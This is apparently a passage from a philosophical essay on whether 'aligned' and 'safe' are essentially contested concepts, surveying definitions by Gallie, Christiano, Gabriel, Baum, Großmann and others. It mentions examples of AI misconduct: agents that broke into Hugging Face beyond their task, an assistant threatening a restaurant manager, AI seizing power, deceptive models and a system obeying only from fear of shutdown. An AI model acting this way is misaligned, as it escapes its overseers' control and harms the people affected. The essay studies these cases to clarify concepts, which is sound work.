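This step is weak because Koselleck comes close to making it true by definition. If he counts a word as a concept only when it is ambiguous, then all concepts are ambiguous, and someone who defines "aligned" precisely can reply that it was only a word. His history of "democracy" also suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity. Once people of every political tendency had adopted the term, they restored some precision by adding adjectives, and spoke of Christian, social or people's democracies. Researchers did the same when they began to say "AI existential safety".

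### Gallie's champions

Gallie gives a fuller account of why people keep arguing about such concepts. He asks readers to imagine a game something like skittles, in which several teams bowl at the same objects. It has no points, judges or seasons. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters think their own team does. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin, although every bowler needs a little of each. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this settles the matter. The teams are competing for the title and also over the criteria for awarding it.

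Gallie thinks that people argue about democracy, art, social justice and the Christian life in the same way. He calls these essentially contested concepts, and gives seven conditions for them:

1. The concept is appraisive, which means that people use it to credit somebody with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently, and at the outset none of the rankings is absurd.
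4. The achievement is open: people may have to modify it considerably as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has at least some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All the rival uses derive from an original exemplar, whose authority every party acknowledges.
7. It is plausible that the competition between the uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

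Gallie added the exemplar and the benefits of competition to answer the objection that the teams may not be rivals at all. On this view, one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they think they are competing only because they are confused about the word "champions". Using two words would then clear up the confusion. Gallie answers that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same earlier team, or the same tradition of teams, and came to value different things in its play.

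### The first five conditions

Gallie discussed politics, art and religion, and the verdicts below come from applying his conditions to AI directly, without a published study to follow.

People generally use "safe" as praise, and a company that announces an aligned model is praising it too. But people can also use both words without praising anything. A programming language is type-safe if it meets a technical requirement, whatever anyone thinks of it. And someone can call a model perfectly aligned with the fraudster who trained it without approving of the model. The words clearly meet the condition only when a speaker calls a system safe or aligned without qualification.

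Alignment and safety each combine several requirements. In its 2014 report, MIRI asked for a system that has beneficial goals, pursues them reliably and lets its programmers correct it. A safe system might be one that rarely malfunctions, refuses to help with weapons and does not harm its users' mental health.

It is harder to say whether the rival camps merely rank the same parts differently. In Gallie's game every team gives each factor some weight, because nobody can bowl with speed alone. An observer who calls the assistant aligned because it obeyed the landlord, even though its truthful letter persuaded the tenant to leave her flat, may still give some weight to other people. The same observer might withdraw the verdict if the landlord had asked for help poisoning her. That observer and one who sides with the tenant do seem to disagree about a ranking. But a researcher who asks only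 whether AI systems might seize control from humans could regret the tenant's loss and still give it no weight in deciding whether the assistant is aligned. This researcher has left out some of the parts, and may be using a different concept.

Openness is the condition that AI meets most easily. People who judged GPT-3 asked whether its text was useful, true and inoffensive. Developers have since built agents that act on other computers, so it now matters a great deal whether a system stays within the intended scope of its task. Nobody could have derived that requirement from a list of what makes a good answer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet it. The meaning of "safe" has changed in the same way, for instance when chatbots became pleasant enough for people to grow dependent on them.

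Gallie also requires the parties to know that they are in a contest, and to use the concept "both aggressively and defensively". The people disputing the meaning of "safe" plainly meet this requirement. Lazar and Nelson argued for a meaning that includes social justice, Tasioulas argued against such a broad meaning, and each was responding to people who used the word differently. People who use "aligned" meet the requirement only partly. Krueger objects to the way companies use the word, and Ouyang and colleagues were careful to say that they had not aligned their model to human values in general. But Jha and colleagues found many definitions that machine learning researchers give only in passing, which means those researchers are not defending their use of the word against a rival definition and may not know that one exists.

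### The shared exemplar

Gallie treats the exemplar loosely. He takes it to be obvious for Christianity. For democracy, he names a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality, or perhaps several such traditions, and points to the many movements that claim inspiration from the French Revolution. For art, he admits that the condition doesn't apply simply or directly, because there have been many independent artistic traditions.

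A plausible exemplar for "safe" is the practice of safety engineers, who look for hazards in advance, find out how components fail, prepare for the worst case and justify whatever risk remains. The exemplar would have to be this practice rather than the engineers' definition, since Gallie has in mind a way of playing that later teams try to revive. Different groups could admire different parts of the practice. Researchers who work on reliability could stress the study of failures, people who fear extinction could stress the worst case, and people who study injustice could ask who has to live with the remaining risk.

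These groups may not all acknowledge the authority of safety engineering. If Krueger is right that people worried about extinction chose the label "AI safety" partly for its respectability, this is some evidence that they accepted the standing of ordinary safety work, but not that they learned their methods from it. Bender also denies that AI ethics and AI safety were ever one group, which is hard to reconcile with the common descent that Gallie requires. So safety engineering looks like a good exemplar for manufacturers and reliability researchers, but a doubtful one for some of the others.

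"Aligned" has no comparable practice behind it, because the rival camps don't agree on any existing system as a model to imitate. They might look instead to a conscientious human agent, such as a lawyer who works hard for her client but won't lie to the court. She is loyal and competent and limits what she will do to other people, though the camps could rank those qualities differently. LaCroix already describes alignment as a problem that arises when somebody delegates a task. But people who fear superintelligence have a reason to reject the comparison, because courts and professional bodies can stop a lawyer who goes wrong, whereas they doubt that anybody could stop a superintelligence.

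Another candidate for the exemplar is the tradition of warnings that runs from Wiener to Yudkowsky, Russell and MIRI. Gallie accepted a tradition of demands as the exemplar for democracy, so he might accept this one too, even though a warning is not an achievement. But product developers need not acknowledge it, since someone can accept everything in the InstructGPT paper and still think Yudkowsky was entirely wrong. The Hugging Face break-in gives the camps a shared example of misalignment, but people can agree that something is a failure without sharing any idea of what success would be.

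If "aligned" has no exemplar, then by Gallie's reasoning it may just be a confusing term that covers several concepts, each of which could have a good definition. A defender might reply that Gallie kept art on his list even though it has no single exemplar. But he introduced the exemplar condition to separate contested concepts from confused ones, and the more loosely he applies it, the less it helps to separate them.

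### Does the competition help?

The last condition is difficult to judge even in Gallie's examples. He wonders whether the rivalry over "democracy" improves democracy or only worsens conflicts with other causes, and he says it isn't a philosopher's job to predict which. Elsewhere he warns that continuing to use rival versions of a concept might utterly frustrate the activity the concept is meant to encourage, or might do more social harm than good.

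Fearnley and Habli's list of effects suggests that rivalry over "safe" helps in some ways and harms in others. The worry about "aligned" is more specific. If Jha and colleagues are right that work on one ideal of alignment can set back another, researchers who pursue rival ideals may be undoing each other's work, which is close to the frustration Gallie feared. In his game, by contrast, the fast bowlers improve because they want to win supporters from the straight bowlers, and nobody's direction gets worse as a result.

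### A neighbouring case: artificial general intelligence

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies Gallie's ideas to a related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" is appraisive, complex and open to revision, and that the rival parties know it is in dispute, but leaves undecided whether they share an exemplar. Based on this partial fit, Aguilera Briones predicts that further evidence about what AI systems can do won't end the disagreement by itself.

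Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six approaches to defining AGI, using sources from 2024 and 2025. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Three approaches did not: Google DeepMind's levels, which sort systems by the depth and breadth of their abilities; a comparison, proposed by a group of 33 authors, of a system's cognitive profile with that of a well-educated adult; and the researcher François Chollet's focus on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. An economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing human labour, and the sixth approach does not use yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that other people still need to repeat the exercise.

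The comparison shows that the definitions differ, but it doesn't clearly support the appeal to Gallie. Aguilera Briones describes the proposals of DeepMind, the 33 authors and Chollet as measuring three different quantities. A sceptic would expect this if the groups were using different concepts rather than disputing a shared one.

Defining AGI is also less pressing than defining alignment. A single system could in principle outperform adults at most tasks, match their cognitive profile and learn new skills as efficiently as they do. People who define AGI differently could then agree that this system had reached it. If ideals of alignment really conflict, no system could satisfy them all at once, so better AI won't produce the same agreement about whether a system is aligned.

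### Origins and present meanings

A critic may object that a word's origin does not determine what it means now. "Planet" comes from a Greek word for wanderer, but astronomers do not use that meaning to decide whether Neptune is a planet.

In the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche rejects the view, which he attributes to Paul Rée, that people punished from the beginning in order to terrify others. He thinks people added this purpose later, under particular circumstances. For Nietzsche, the first purpose of punishment does not fix its meaning, and he would say the same of its most recent purpose.

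Gallie expected a related complaint, that he had confused the rules for using a concept with the events that led people to use it. He accepts that these are different. He says that people come to understand a concept in physics better by getting better at making deductions with it, and that its history hardly matters. But he thinks people understand appraisive concepts best by comparing their present use with earlier ones. He admits that he is simply asserting this, but it is plausible for "aligned". A reader who knows that MIRI refused to count a system as aligned merely because it seemed to behave well can see what a high score from human raters doesn't measure. This is a good reason to study the history before choosing a definition, but not a reason to think that no definition could last.

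### Past change and future agreement

The history also can't prove that people will never agree, since they have settled many other questions after long argument. Gallie contrasts his concepts with scientific theories, most of which are eventually decisively defeated because scientists have generally accepted methods for deciding between rivals. People who argue about democracy have no similar method, but that doesn't rule out their finding one in the future.

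Gallie partly concedes the point in a footnote. He says that even if people rank the parts of a complex achievement differently, experience might show that one ranking is universally more acceptable than the others. Openness makes this unlikely, because future circumstances may bring out unnoticed virtues in any of the teams. His claim that such a result "could hardly be expected" is a prediction, so it leaves agreement possible.

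The forecast seems sound for AI as long as the technology keeps changing quickly. A group that agreed in 2022 on what makes a chatbot aligned would have had to start again when its chatbots became agents. The forecast would be weaker if AI systems stopped changing, or if their new abilities stopped raising new kinds of questions.

### Being disputed and being essentially contested

People dispute many words that have good definitions, sometimes because they haven't read the definitions. The encyclopedia article *Essentially contested concept* reports a distinction by a scholar named Clarke: calling a concept "contested" describes the dispute, while calling it "contestable" attributes part of the dispute to the concept itself. The disputes over "aligned" and "safe" show that people contest these words, but it still has to be argued that the concepts themselves are part of the reason.

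There may be no firm case for essentially contested concepts. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a study of Gallie's thesis and its critics, concludes that attempts to make one have "arguably failed". Pennanen also thinks that most readers have misunderstood Gallie's seven conditions by treating them all as properties of a concept, when some concern its meaning and the rest concern what people do with it. He traces the disputes to how people use concepts rather than to a special structure inside certain concepts. On his account, people use concepts to persuade one another about human concerns when they have to decide something and can reasonably disagree about it.

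Pennanen's revision fits AI better than the original does, because it allows the same word to be contestable in one use and not in another. A researcher who reports that a model scored 80 per cent on an alignment test, and uses "alignment" only as the name of the test, gives no one a reason for endless dispute. If an executive cites the result to persuade customers that the model is aligned and deserves their trust, the customers must decide whether to trust it, and can reasonably ask whether the test covered what matters to them. The revision also makes the historical argument less central. An earlier article by Pennanen in Finnish, *Tulkintoja olennaisesti kiistellyistä käsitteistä*, distinguishes four ways of reading Gallie: through the properties of concepts, social processes, historical change and politics. People could accept that disputes over "safe" are essential on social or political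 grounds without taking a view on the word's history.

Gallie argues that reasons as well as interests can move people in these disputes, though a company does have money at stake when it calls its product safe. In his example, a fine performance by the fast bowlers persuades a wavering supporter to change sides. Committed supporters of the other teams don't change, but the performance shakes them slightly, and they see that their own team needs an answer to it. The performance therefore has some rational force even for people it doesn't convert.

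The Hugging Face break-in could work like that. A researcher who had judged alignment mainly by how well models follow instructions might now give more weight to whether they respect limits. A colleague might still put instruction-following first but admit that the incident counts against that view. If the dispute were only a clash of interests, the colleague would have no reason to admit this.

### Stipulating a meaning

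A simpler objection is that anyone may stipulate a meaning and work with it. Gallie himself says that one thing a philosopher can do about a disputed term is propose a meaning and hope the disputants adopt it. Koselleck reports that Prussian law did not treat Prussia as a single state until 1848, but he still allows historians to define "state" for their own purposes and apply it to the High Middle Ages, provided they have studied how the concept changed.

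A stipulated definition can be precise and useful, and a later change in ordinary usage doesn't make it false. But its usefulness is limited when somebody wants other people to act on it. Suppose a company stipulates that a model is "safe" if it refuses 99 per cent of a list of dangerous requests. If the company would be content to call the model "list-compliant" instead, the stipulation is harmless. If it insists on "safe", it presumably wants the approval that the word already carries, and its critics can ask whether refusing items on a list is enough to justify that approval.

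### The case of "planet"

In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet in the Solar System as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the last requirement because it shares its region with many other icy bodies. Some planetary scientists rejected the definition, including Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto. They prefer one based on a body's intrinsic properties, under which Pluto is still a planet.

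People who believe in definitions can cite the word "planet" in their favor. Its meaning had changed repeatedly. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, and nineteenth-century astronomers counted Ceres for several decades before reclassifying it as an asteroid. Astronomers still wrote a definition in 2006. Textbooks adopted it, most people now say there are eight planets, and the remaining critics understand what they mean.

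The other side can also cite this example. The argument continues twenty years after the vote. The definition also excludes planets orbiting other stars, so even its supporters need another one for those. The two camps use the word for different purposes. Scientists who study how orbits develop care whether a body dominates its region, while those who study mountains and atmospheres care more about whether it is large enough to be round.

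Gallie would probably not have counted "planet" as essentially contested. He suspected that no purely naturalistic concept would meet his conditions, because it is usually absurd to insist on one way of classifying plain facts when another is logically just as good. Astronomers can use one classification for orbits and another for geology. In *Conceptual History*, Helge Jordheim similarly describes historical concepts as more ambiguous, and therefore more contested, than names for things in the physical world. "Planet" seems to lie in between, since many people spoke of Pluto's demotion, as if being a planet were a rank.

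"Planet" has a long history of changing meanings, and scientists still disagree about it, yet it probably isn't essentially contested. A similar history and continuing disagreement therefore would not show that "aligned" or "safe" is essentially contested.

The vote on Pluto is a poor guide to how much a vote on the definition of AI safety could achieve. An astronomer who lost the vote on Pluto could go on studying it as before. People who lost a vote on what counts as safe AI might have to live with systems they consider dangerous, so they would have a much stronger reason to reopen the question.

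### A narrower argument

History alone, then, does not make a definition impossible. The argument is stronger if it starts from how people use the words. They use "safe", and often "aligned", in deciding whether to release, buy or trust a system. They have to weigh several considerations without an agreed method, and new systems keep adding ones that nobody had thought of.

Anyone who writes a definition for that purpose has to decide how much of the weighing to leave open. People can keep the safety engineers' definition, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, even if they change their minds about which risks are unacceptable. But two observers could accept this definition and still give opposite verdicts on the landlord's assistant. A definition that fixed the weights would settle the landlord's case, but anyone who weighed the tenant's home differently would have a reason to dispute the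 definition. People who had accepted it might also have a reason to dispute it once they met a system its drafters never imagined.

This argument is stronger for "safe" than for "aligned". The groups that argue about "safe" plausibly share an exemplar, though some may not recognise it. If the groups that argue about "aligned" share none, they may be answering different questions, such as whether a system does what its user wants and whether it would try to take control. Each of those questions might have a precise and lasting answer, as the question of type safety does for programming languages. "Aligned" would still have no final definition, but people could solve most of the problem by using several words instead.

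## Can one definition of alignment cover every use of the word?

A single definition that covered every current use of "aligned" would save researchers from needing several words, but it would have to fit a chatbot that follows instructions, a superintelligence that pursues beneficial goals, and a product that treats outsiders fairly. Most people who have tried to write one have either defined one of these uses and left the rest to other words, or left part of the definition for each reader to specify.

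### Christiano's intent alignment

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, a definition now called intent alignment. He compared such a system to a human assistant who tries her hardest to do what her employer wants.

Christiano's definition depends heavily on the word "trying". Suppose a system goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano calls this system aligned because it is trying to do what she wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is and so isn't trying to buy oranges. An aligned system may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a bad side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. Teaching it more about the world would make it a better assistant without making it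 more aligned.

Christiano deliberately left a lot out of his definition. An aligned system would try to find out what is right if its operator wants that, but it need not succeed. A hostile AI that its makers have locked in a secure box is not aligned, even if it never hurts anyone. The definition also refers to nobody except the operator, so the landlord's assistant is aligned whatever happens to the tenant.

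One of the definition's early critics worried about a system that damages its operator's values while trying to help her. She might ask it for advice on a moral question and get a wrong argument that she finds irresistible. On Christiano's definition, the system is aligned and has made an error. The critic thought that errors like this could be as urgent as bad motives, and that reserving the word "alignment" for motives made such errors look less important.

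Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most. He still wanted a name for the problem of motives, so that people could discuss it separately. A supporter added that a well-motivated AI would make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction. That is a good reason to have the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept should be called "alignment". Christiano said he had no strong view about whether it should.

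Christiano also called his own definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine to try. He thought it was a mistake to say that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. He found "what H wants" even harder to define. He hoped the definition would turn out to match a more exact concept, but thought this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress.

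The imprecision matters for a system like GPT-3, which OpenAI's researchers described as not aligned with its users. If GPT-3 was only continuing text, it may not have been trying to do anything for anyone, and Christiano doubted that the term means much for systems too weak to recognise their operator. So the definition may not classify GPT-3 as either aligned or misaligned, even though the model played a large part in making the word popular. Christiano's definition is also narrower than MIRI's from 2014, which required a system to pursue beneficial goals reliably, although Christiano took the two to be basically the same.

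### Gabriel's targets

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked in 2020 what an AI system should be aligned with. He considered six candidates, which include two kinds of preference, and found a problem with each:

1. Instructions: the system does what a person tells it to do. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
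2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means. This would get the boat to the finish line, but people can also intend to do harm.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that she prefers. Somebody who has been poor all her life may have learned to want very little.
4. Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and well informed. A rational and well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.
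5. Interests: it does what is objectively best for her. Stealing might be in her interest, but that doesn't entitle her to steal.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. Somebody then has to decide which individual or society.

Gabriel preferred the last option, expressed as a set of principles. Principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system could follow a person's instructions unless doing so would harm somebody else, which is roughly John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Under that principle, the assistant could write the landlord's letter only if persuading a tenant to leave doesn't count as harming her.

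He looked for *fair* principles, which he didn't think had to come from the true moral theory. Even if philosophers found that theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed. He suggested three ways to find fair principles. One is to find principles that people already accept for different reasons, as many do with human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or some other method.

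Gabriel thought that people behind a veil of ignorance would probably want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he thought they might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. A system would then have to benefit the world's poorest people before anyone could call it aligned, which is far from the word's everyday use. InstructGPT, which OpenAI built to follow its users' intentions, would have failed this test no matter how well it followed them.

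Principles also leave a lot undecided. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents. The documents converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially on what these meant and whom they covered. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that this is a general feature of alignment by principles. When people label which of two answers is better, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer in a substantial share of the comparisons. A person or model then has to interpret the principles, and Razeghi points out that many of these interpretations only show up in the answers a model gives after release. Two models with the same written principles could therefore treat the landlord differently.

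### Gabriel and Keeling's revision

*A Matter of Principle* (2025), which Gabriel wrote with Geoff Keeling of Google, makes fair process central to the account by arguing that an AI system should be aligned with the principles that fair processes produce. Gabriel and Keeling reject two popular alternatives, aligning AI with human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They say that neither gives enough guidance to a system that many parties use in many settings. They also think the usual justification for both is the wrong kind, because it ignores the need to justify an AI's actions to the people they affect.

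The tenant is such a person. Under Christiano's definition, her complaint is irrelevant to whether the assistant is aligned, but under this one, somebody owes her a justification that she could accept without sharing the landlord's outlook. That requirement is an advantage if "aligned" is supposed to mean that a system deserves approval. The drawback is that researchers can only guess whether a model is aligned until someone has carried out the process, or at least worked out what it would produce.

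Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than a single correct set of values, but says it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, because people who disagree about who should govern often agree on how to hold an election. But people also disagree about electoral systems, and nobody has yet designed a process that would cover everyone a widely used AI affects.

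Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, finds a different difficulty. It isn't clear whether a fair process is meant to approximate the moral truth or to replace that aim with public justifiability. Suppose a fair process approves a principle that later generations recognise as a serious injustice. A system that followed the principle was misaligned all along if the process was meant to track moral truth, but aligned if the aim was public justifiability. Gabriel warned in 2020 against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, because people may be making moral errors that they can't see.

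*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests relying less on public involvement in training an AI and more on making it accountable to the people it makes decisions about. People usually accept controversial decisions by unelected public health officials because the officials answer to elected bodies and can give reasons that others can challenge. On this approach, the tenant might care less about whether the assistant's principles came from the right source than about having somewhere to complain.

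### Baum's taxonomy

Baum doubts that knowing the true moral theory would settle alignment. He imagines that philosophers discover this theory, everyone accepts it, and engineers build it into every AI agent. The Jones family sends one of these agents to do the weekly shopping, but it goes off to dig wells instead, because the theory requires an agent without moral standing of its own to help those in greatest need before running errands for comfortable families. The agent is morally perfect, but it hasn't done what the family asked.

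Baum concludes that "aligned" is incomplete on its own, and that researchers should specify three things. The *aim* is the kind of standard that a system should meet, such as safety, ethics, law or the user's intent. The *constituency* is the person or group whose standard it is. The *scope* is either the outcome or how the system brings it about. In another of his examples, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam achieves the outcome Peter wanted, but may have done so by threatening the shift manager. If Peter approves of the threat, Adam is aligned with him on both the outcome and the method, but still seriously violates everyone else's ethical standards.

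His general definition turns this into a matter of degree. Let Y be an aim, such as ethics, and let X be one standard for it, such as utilitarianism. Let p be the proportion of the system's behaviour, in all the contexts relevant to X, that is consistent with X. Then

degree of alignment = f(p), where f is strictly increasing.

The system is perfectly aligned with X if p = 1, and sufficiently aligned if it meets X often enough in a wide enough range of foreseeable contexts. Baum does not specify how much is enough, because this depends on the case.

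The formula doesn't account for how serious a violation is. Suppose a standard forbids both rudeness and fraud. One assistant is rude in two of every hundred replies but never commits fraud, while another commits fraud in one of every hundred replies and is otherwise faultless. The second has the higher p, so the formula ranks it as more aligned whichever increasing function one picks. Few people would accept that ranking. Baum could fix this by giving worse violations more weight, but he would need a basis for the weights, and people who accept the same rules may still disagree about how much worse fraud is than rudeness.

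The formula also doesn't easily account for motives. A system that obeyed its user in every relevant context, but only because it feared being shut down, would score perfectly by the standard of the user's wishes, yet Christiano would deny that it was aligned. Baum wants ethically aligned systems to act for the right reasons, so he could add a standard for motives, but the current formula measures behaviour.

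Only what Baum calls all-things-considered alignment could unify the different aims. A system would have it if it succeeded on all of them together, most importantly safety, ethics, law and effectiveness at its task. But Baum doubts that the idea is coherent, because the aims may conflict. An AI that assassinated a tyrant might, for the sake of argument, do what morality required and still break the law. No system can perfectly meet incompatible demands. It might meet them all *sufficiently*, but someone would first have to decide how much illegality is acceptable in exchange for how much moral improvement. Baum thinks fair public processes are plausible candidates for settling this, which again raises Gabriel and Keeling's problem of defining such a process.

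So the taxonomy puts the conceptions into a common format but doesn't merge them into one. Anyone can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because both scales measure temperature, but nobody has a formula for converting a score for legality into a score for obedience. The format is still useful because two researchers who fill in Baum's three blanks will at least find out whether they disagree about Adam or are talking about different people's standards.

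### Leaving it to ordinary usage

Another way to get a single meaning is to rely on how people use the word instead of writing a definition. In *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, Negozio (2025) wants isolated superintelligences to check proofs of one another's alignment, so he has to explain what they would be proving. He says the meaning of "alignment" is fixed by its ordinary use in human discourse, which a superintelligence could work out from an enormous number of examples more reliably than any individual could. He argues that this is better than a rigid formula, which may contain loopholes or miss what people had in mind.

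This method has some merit, because people can usually recognise cruelty without being able to define it, and a definition of cruelty would probably omit some cruel acts. But the method works only as far as people agree on how to use the word. *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’* lists six problems that people call "the alignment problem" or the core of alignment research. They include preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI reasoning intelligible to humans, getting AI to solve problems as specified, and making sure that AI doesn't erode human agency. Someone who learned the word from ordinary usage would learn to apply it to all six.

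Negozio expects superintelligences to agree on what "alignment" means, because he conjectures that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence increases. They might agree, but the truth they agreed on could be that the word has several meanings. Negozio considers this possibility, and would then accept a proof of alignment under any one valid interpretation. A superintelligence could therefore pass by proving that it meets the least demanding one, such as always obeying its owner, even if its owner was planning a massacre.

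In *The problem with the word alignment*, a commenter on the list of six problems replied that people should keep the word and specify more precisely what they mean by it. This is easier than getting everyone to change their vocabulary. It also implies that people don't all use the word with the same meaning, since otherwise they wouldn't need to specify theirs.

### Großmann's case that alignment is not well defined

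Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined because it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values. His other two main claims are that even when people specify a target, they generally can't guarantee that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use, and that a system could meet its target and still contribute to serious harm through its interactions with people, institutions and other AI systems.

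The first claim starts from two senses of "misaligned". In one sense, a system is misaligned if it departs from a specified target. OpenAI and METR use the word roughly this way when they apply it to unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, whether or not anyone gets hurt. In a broader sense, people call a system misaligned because its behaviour has harmful results. Großmann argues that harmful results can't establish misalignment in the first sense, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident. A misaligned system may also happen to do no harm, as when an agent ignores its limits and breaks into a computer with nothing on it.

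Großmann therefore wants people to fix the target in advance, so that they can't call every bad outcome unintended afterwards, but he thinks they will struggle to do it. Deciding what the target should be is a normative problem, and finding out what humans want and what an action will lead to is an epistemic one. He imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind. The work looks harmless, but a new pathogen that relies on similar binding may already exist unnoticed in the wild. If so, the same work could help somebody build a weapon, and whether the AI should have assisted depends on a fact that nobody knew.

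The target can also change over time, and AI systems may help to change it. Großmann calls this performative target shift. For instance, people who talk to AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act on their own. They would then judge the systems by standards the systems had helped create.

These are good reasons to doubt that "human values" names a single target, but weaker reasons to think that "aligned with" has no definition. One can define alignment with a given target without knowing which target to choose. Großmann accepts that people can specify targets for narrow tasks, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Change over time doesn't rule out a definition either, since one can date the target and say that an assistant is aligned with what its user wanted in March but not with what she wanted in June. The date doesn't settle which month should count,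 especially if the assistant talked her into the change, but that is a question about which target to choose.

Großmann is sympathetic to a definition by McKinlay and colleagues, who call value alignment "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The process aims to put abstract values into practice in different contexts while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This fits his view that safety needs continual adjustment. As a general definition it has a gap, because it describes an activity and people usually want to know about a system. If two companies went through the process with equal care and one still released a model that deceives its users, people would need another word for what was wrong with that model.

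### Aimability and goalcraft

Some people on internet forums about AI risk have suggested replacing "alignment" with two new words. *Aimability* means making AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether good or bad. *Goalcraft* means choosing goals for AI systems that lead to the best outcomes. The person who proposed these words had run informal polls on Twitter, in which people split fairly evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant. The polls are weak evidence about researchers, but they suggest that the confusion is common.

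The proposal compares the two problems to designing a car's engine and deciding where to drive. Engineers can do the first without knowing much about the second, so it would be odd to use one word for both. Most technical work on alignment is about aimability, where researchers can improve a measurement and publish a paper. The practical worry is that if the problem of choosing goals has no name, people may neglect it and leave the choice to whoever controls the most powerful systems.

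With these terms, both observers in the landlord's case can agree that his assistant was easy to aim, and then argue about whether it should have had a goal that conflicted with his.

This distinction is different from the one between inner and outer alignment, though some readers replied that those terms already covered it. Outer alignment means that the formal objective matches what the designer had in mind, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. Both belong to aimability because they concern getting a machine to do what its designer intends, not what the designer ought to intend.

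Gabriel's 2020 article contains a better objection, although he wasn't discussing these words. He doubted that engineers could first solve the technical problem and then load in whatever values they liked. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as utilitarianism. It is less obvious how to use it to build an agent that respects rights, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would increase the total. If Gabriel is right, the choice of training method partly determines which values a system can be given. The technical problem and the choice of values would still be different problems, but researchers couldn't safely put off the second until they had finished the first.

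Aimability has the same problem as alignment. An AI's creator, developer, owner and user may intend different things. If the company that built the landlord's assistant meant it to stay out of housing disputes, the assistant did what its user intended but not what its developer intended. A hostile AI under tight control may do exactly what its makers intend without trying to please them, so it would be aimed but not aligned in Christiano's sense. Anyone who cares about these differences will want to split aimability as well. Naming the six problems separately would take at least six words, and some readers doubted that even "goalcraft" would catch on, partly because it sounds like something from fantasy fiction.

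### Is agreement with a target enough?

Most of these definitions share a basic form, in which a system is aligned if it agrees with some target. They differ on what the target is and what has to agree with it. Perhaps this form is the shared concept of alignment, while intent alignment, fair principles and the rest are conceptions of it.

As it stands, the formula "agrees with some target" rules out no system, because a complete description of whatever a system does can serve as its target. An AI that seizes power from humans agrees perfectly with the goal of seizing power from humans. Rawls's concept of justice is also thin, but it rules some things out. A state that gave people rights on a ruler's whim would violate it on any serious conception of justice.

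One could add that the target must have a rightful claim to guide the system. The AI that seizes power would then not count as aligned, since having a goal doesn't give that goal any authority over what the AI should do. "Rightful" is as open as Rawls's "arbitrary" and "proper", so the different camps can accept the formula and argue about what satisfies it. One camp might say that an operator's wishes have the best claim, while Gabriel and Keeling would say that the products of a fair process do. They would then be disagreeing about the same question, whereas without the added condition each has simply specified a different target.

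This seems to be a reasonable account of what people mean when they call a system aligned without saying with whom, but it doesn't cover every use. Someone who says that a model is aligned with the fraudster who trained it doesn't mean that the fraudster has a rightful claim to anything. Christiano's definition likewise refers to an operator without requiring that she deserve obedience.

Other uses hardly involve agreement. Making an AI's reasoning intelligible is one of the six problems that people call the alignment problem, but a system can be intelligible and still disagree with everyone. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success partly by whether people can get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence from superintelligent agents, which might be possible even if people didn't share the agents' values.

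LaCroix also thinks agreement is not enough. He bases his structural definition on the economics of delegation and describes alignment along three axes: how well the system's objective captures the real goal of the person who delegates the task, how well that person can observe and verify what the system does, and whose interests count. On his account, a system with a perfectly specified objective can still fail to be aligned if people can't effectively monitor its outputs. He would therefore not call an assistant aligned if it was devoted to its operator but impossible to inspect, although Christiano would.

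LaCroix and Christiano also disagree about what an AI's values are. LaCroix takes them to be its objective function, which people program. Christiano uses his example of reproductive fitness to argue that a system's motives can differ from the objective it was optimised for. If he is right, a system could have a flawless objective function and still have the wrong motives, and LaCroix's first axis would not cover the problem.

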